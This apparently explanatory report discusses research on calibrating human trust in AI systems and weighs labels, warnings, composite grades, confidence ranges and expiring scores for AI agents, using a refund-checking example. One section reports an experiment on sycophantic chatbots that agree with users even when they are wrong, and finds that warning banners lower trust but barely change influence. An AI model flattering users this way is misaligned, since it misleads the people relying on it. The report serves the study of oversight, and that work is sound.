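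Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the United Kingdom rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, and recorded only their opinions. Before the ratings, one group saw no examples of the AI's work. Three other groups each saw a different set: examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

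The fifth group rated individual assessments differently from the group that saw no examples, although Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent. After they accounted for differences between participants, such as how much they generally tend to trust AI, the warning had no clear effect on a 30-question measure of trust in the whole system. A company that used only a general questionnaire like this one might miss a change in how its staff judge individual refunds.

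Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they got, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They compared people's ratings with how well the AI had done on the 15 cases each person saw. That performance varied between sets of cases, so the gap between ratings and performance would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set of cases explained 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about another 5 percent. Participants also never learned which assessments were correct, which may be why their judgment didn't improve as they went along.

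The experiment on AI that flatters its users gives a better idea of how far a warning can change opinions without changing what people intend to do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* divided 2,610 participants into four groups, three of which saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One banner only identified the chatbot as AI and made no detectable difference. The other two warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong.

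The table shows the effects of those two warnings compared with no banner, as fractions of the typical spread among individuals.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Same warning, plus its possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08, could be chance | −0.09, could be chance |
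| Willingness to make amends | +0.06, could be chance | −0.01, could be chance |

The difference between opinion and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. −0.09 is close to −0.11, and the true effect on people's belief that they were in the right could have been as large as −0.2, which would still be small.

The researchers also measured intentions rather than actions. For example, they asked participants whether they should apologize, but didn't find out whether anyone did. A company that adds a warning to its agent's score should count how many planted errors its staff catch, because staff could report less trust in the agent on a survey and still approve just as many bad refunds.

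#### Labels with several parts

*Bridging the Communication Gap* describes interviews with 16 people, most of whom used or built AI at work. The interviewees looked at labels that combined a letter grade with separate figures for accuracy, robustness, speed and power use. One image-recognition model got an A with an accuracy of 63 percent, while another got a C with 81 percent. The first was faster and used less power, which raised its overall grade. A buyer who looked only at the letter would have chosen the model that makes about twice as many errors.

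The interviewees liked being able to compare models quickly, but several misunderstood the details. One thought "robustness" meant the model rarely made things up, when it measured how well the model handled distorted images. Another couldn't tell how much each figure counted toward the grade. So a careful reader can use the figures to spot a misleading grade, but only if she knows what they mean.

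The choice of parts can also affect what people care about. The interviewees hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they needed from AI, but discussed it at length once they saw it on the label. A buyer who saw a separate rating for refund errors might start asking vendors about them. A vendor that chose the parts could direct the buyer's attention to whatever its agent did best.

Several interviewees liked the idea of adjusting the weights to suit their own work. That would fix a weakness of published scores, since buyers have different jobs and costs. But if a company requires a score of 80, it should set the weights before anyone compares agents. Otherwise, a department could adjust them until its favorite passed.

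Another compromise is to show one score that readers can open to see its parts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends this for ratings of doctors and health plans, though its guidance, *Let Consumers Drill Down to Components of Roll-Up Scores*, acknowledges that only some people will look at the details. In interviews about ratings of how well doctors prescribe medicines, *A pilot qualitative study to explore stakeholder opinions regarding prescribing quality indicators* found that health professionals wanted outsiders to see only the overall score, because they feared that outsiders would misread the details. The outsiders all wanted both the overall score and the details. Vendors may make the same argument against publishing an agent's weakest results, and they will sometimes be right that a buyer would misunderstand those results.

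#### Ranges and separate scores

A range can show that a test was too small to settle a decision. Suppose an agent gets 392 of 400 test jobs right. Its score is 98 percent, but its true accuracy on such jobs could plausibly be anywhere from 96 to 99 percent. If an error costs $100 and a check costs $3, the company should check the agent's jobs only if its accuracy is below 97 percent. The score alone suggests that the company can stop checking, but the range extends below 97 percent, so the company should test the agent on more jobs first.

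People can misread ranges too. *Evaluation of a new design solution for the visualisation* describes a chart that showed a range for each hospital's performance. The chart could show only whether a hospital was better than average, worse, or not clearly different, but readers often used it to rank hospitals. The researchers left the ranges out of their new design. For an agent, a sentence such as "this test was too small to show whether you can stop checking" might work better than two percentages. A range also accounts only for chance in the test, so a buyer couldn't tell from it that her own refunds are harder than the ones tested.

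Separate scores by task address that problem more directly. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* wanted labels to show how good a model was in each area of use. Nobody in these studies had to decide how much to rely on a system after seeing such scores, so the argument for them is mostly arithmetic, like that in the refund example. In the health-plan research, people were more likely to choose a high-value plan when its quality stars were next to its cost. A company could similarly show an agent's score for large refunds beside the setting that lets it pay them without approval.

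#### Scores that expire

Some interviewees also wanted AI labels to show more clearly how recent the test results were. An expiry date goes further by making the score invalid after a certain time or when the vendor changes the agent. Expiry after a change makes sense because people may keep guarding against the old version's mistakes and miss the new version's. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent updates can lead people to accept or reject an AI's advice at the wrong times, even when the updates make it more accurate overall.

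Strict expiry could leave buyers without a valid score for most of the year. Suppose a vendor had adopted each of the three OpenAI models released between September 2 and November 17, 2026, and retesting took six weeks. The second model would have replaced the first before testing of the first was finished. The second model's test would have ended on November 10, a week before the third model came out, so the agent would have had a valid score for only one week out of eleven.

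If a company required approval for every action by an agent without a valid score, its staff would have to review everything the agent did for the other ten weeks. Without such a rule, removing the score might not make anyone more careful. Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues delegated about as often without accuracy figures as with them, and they chose worse systems when they had none. Buyers might do better with an old score clearly marked with a note such as "tested on an earlier version." They could use whatever information in it still applies and check a sample of the new version's work.
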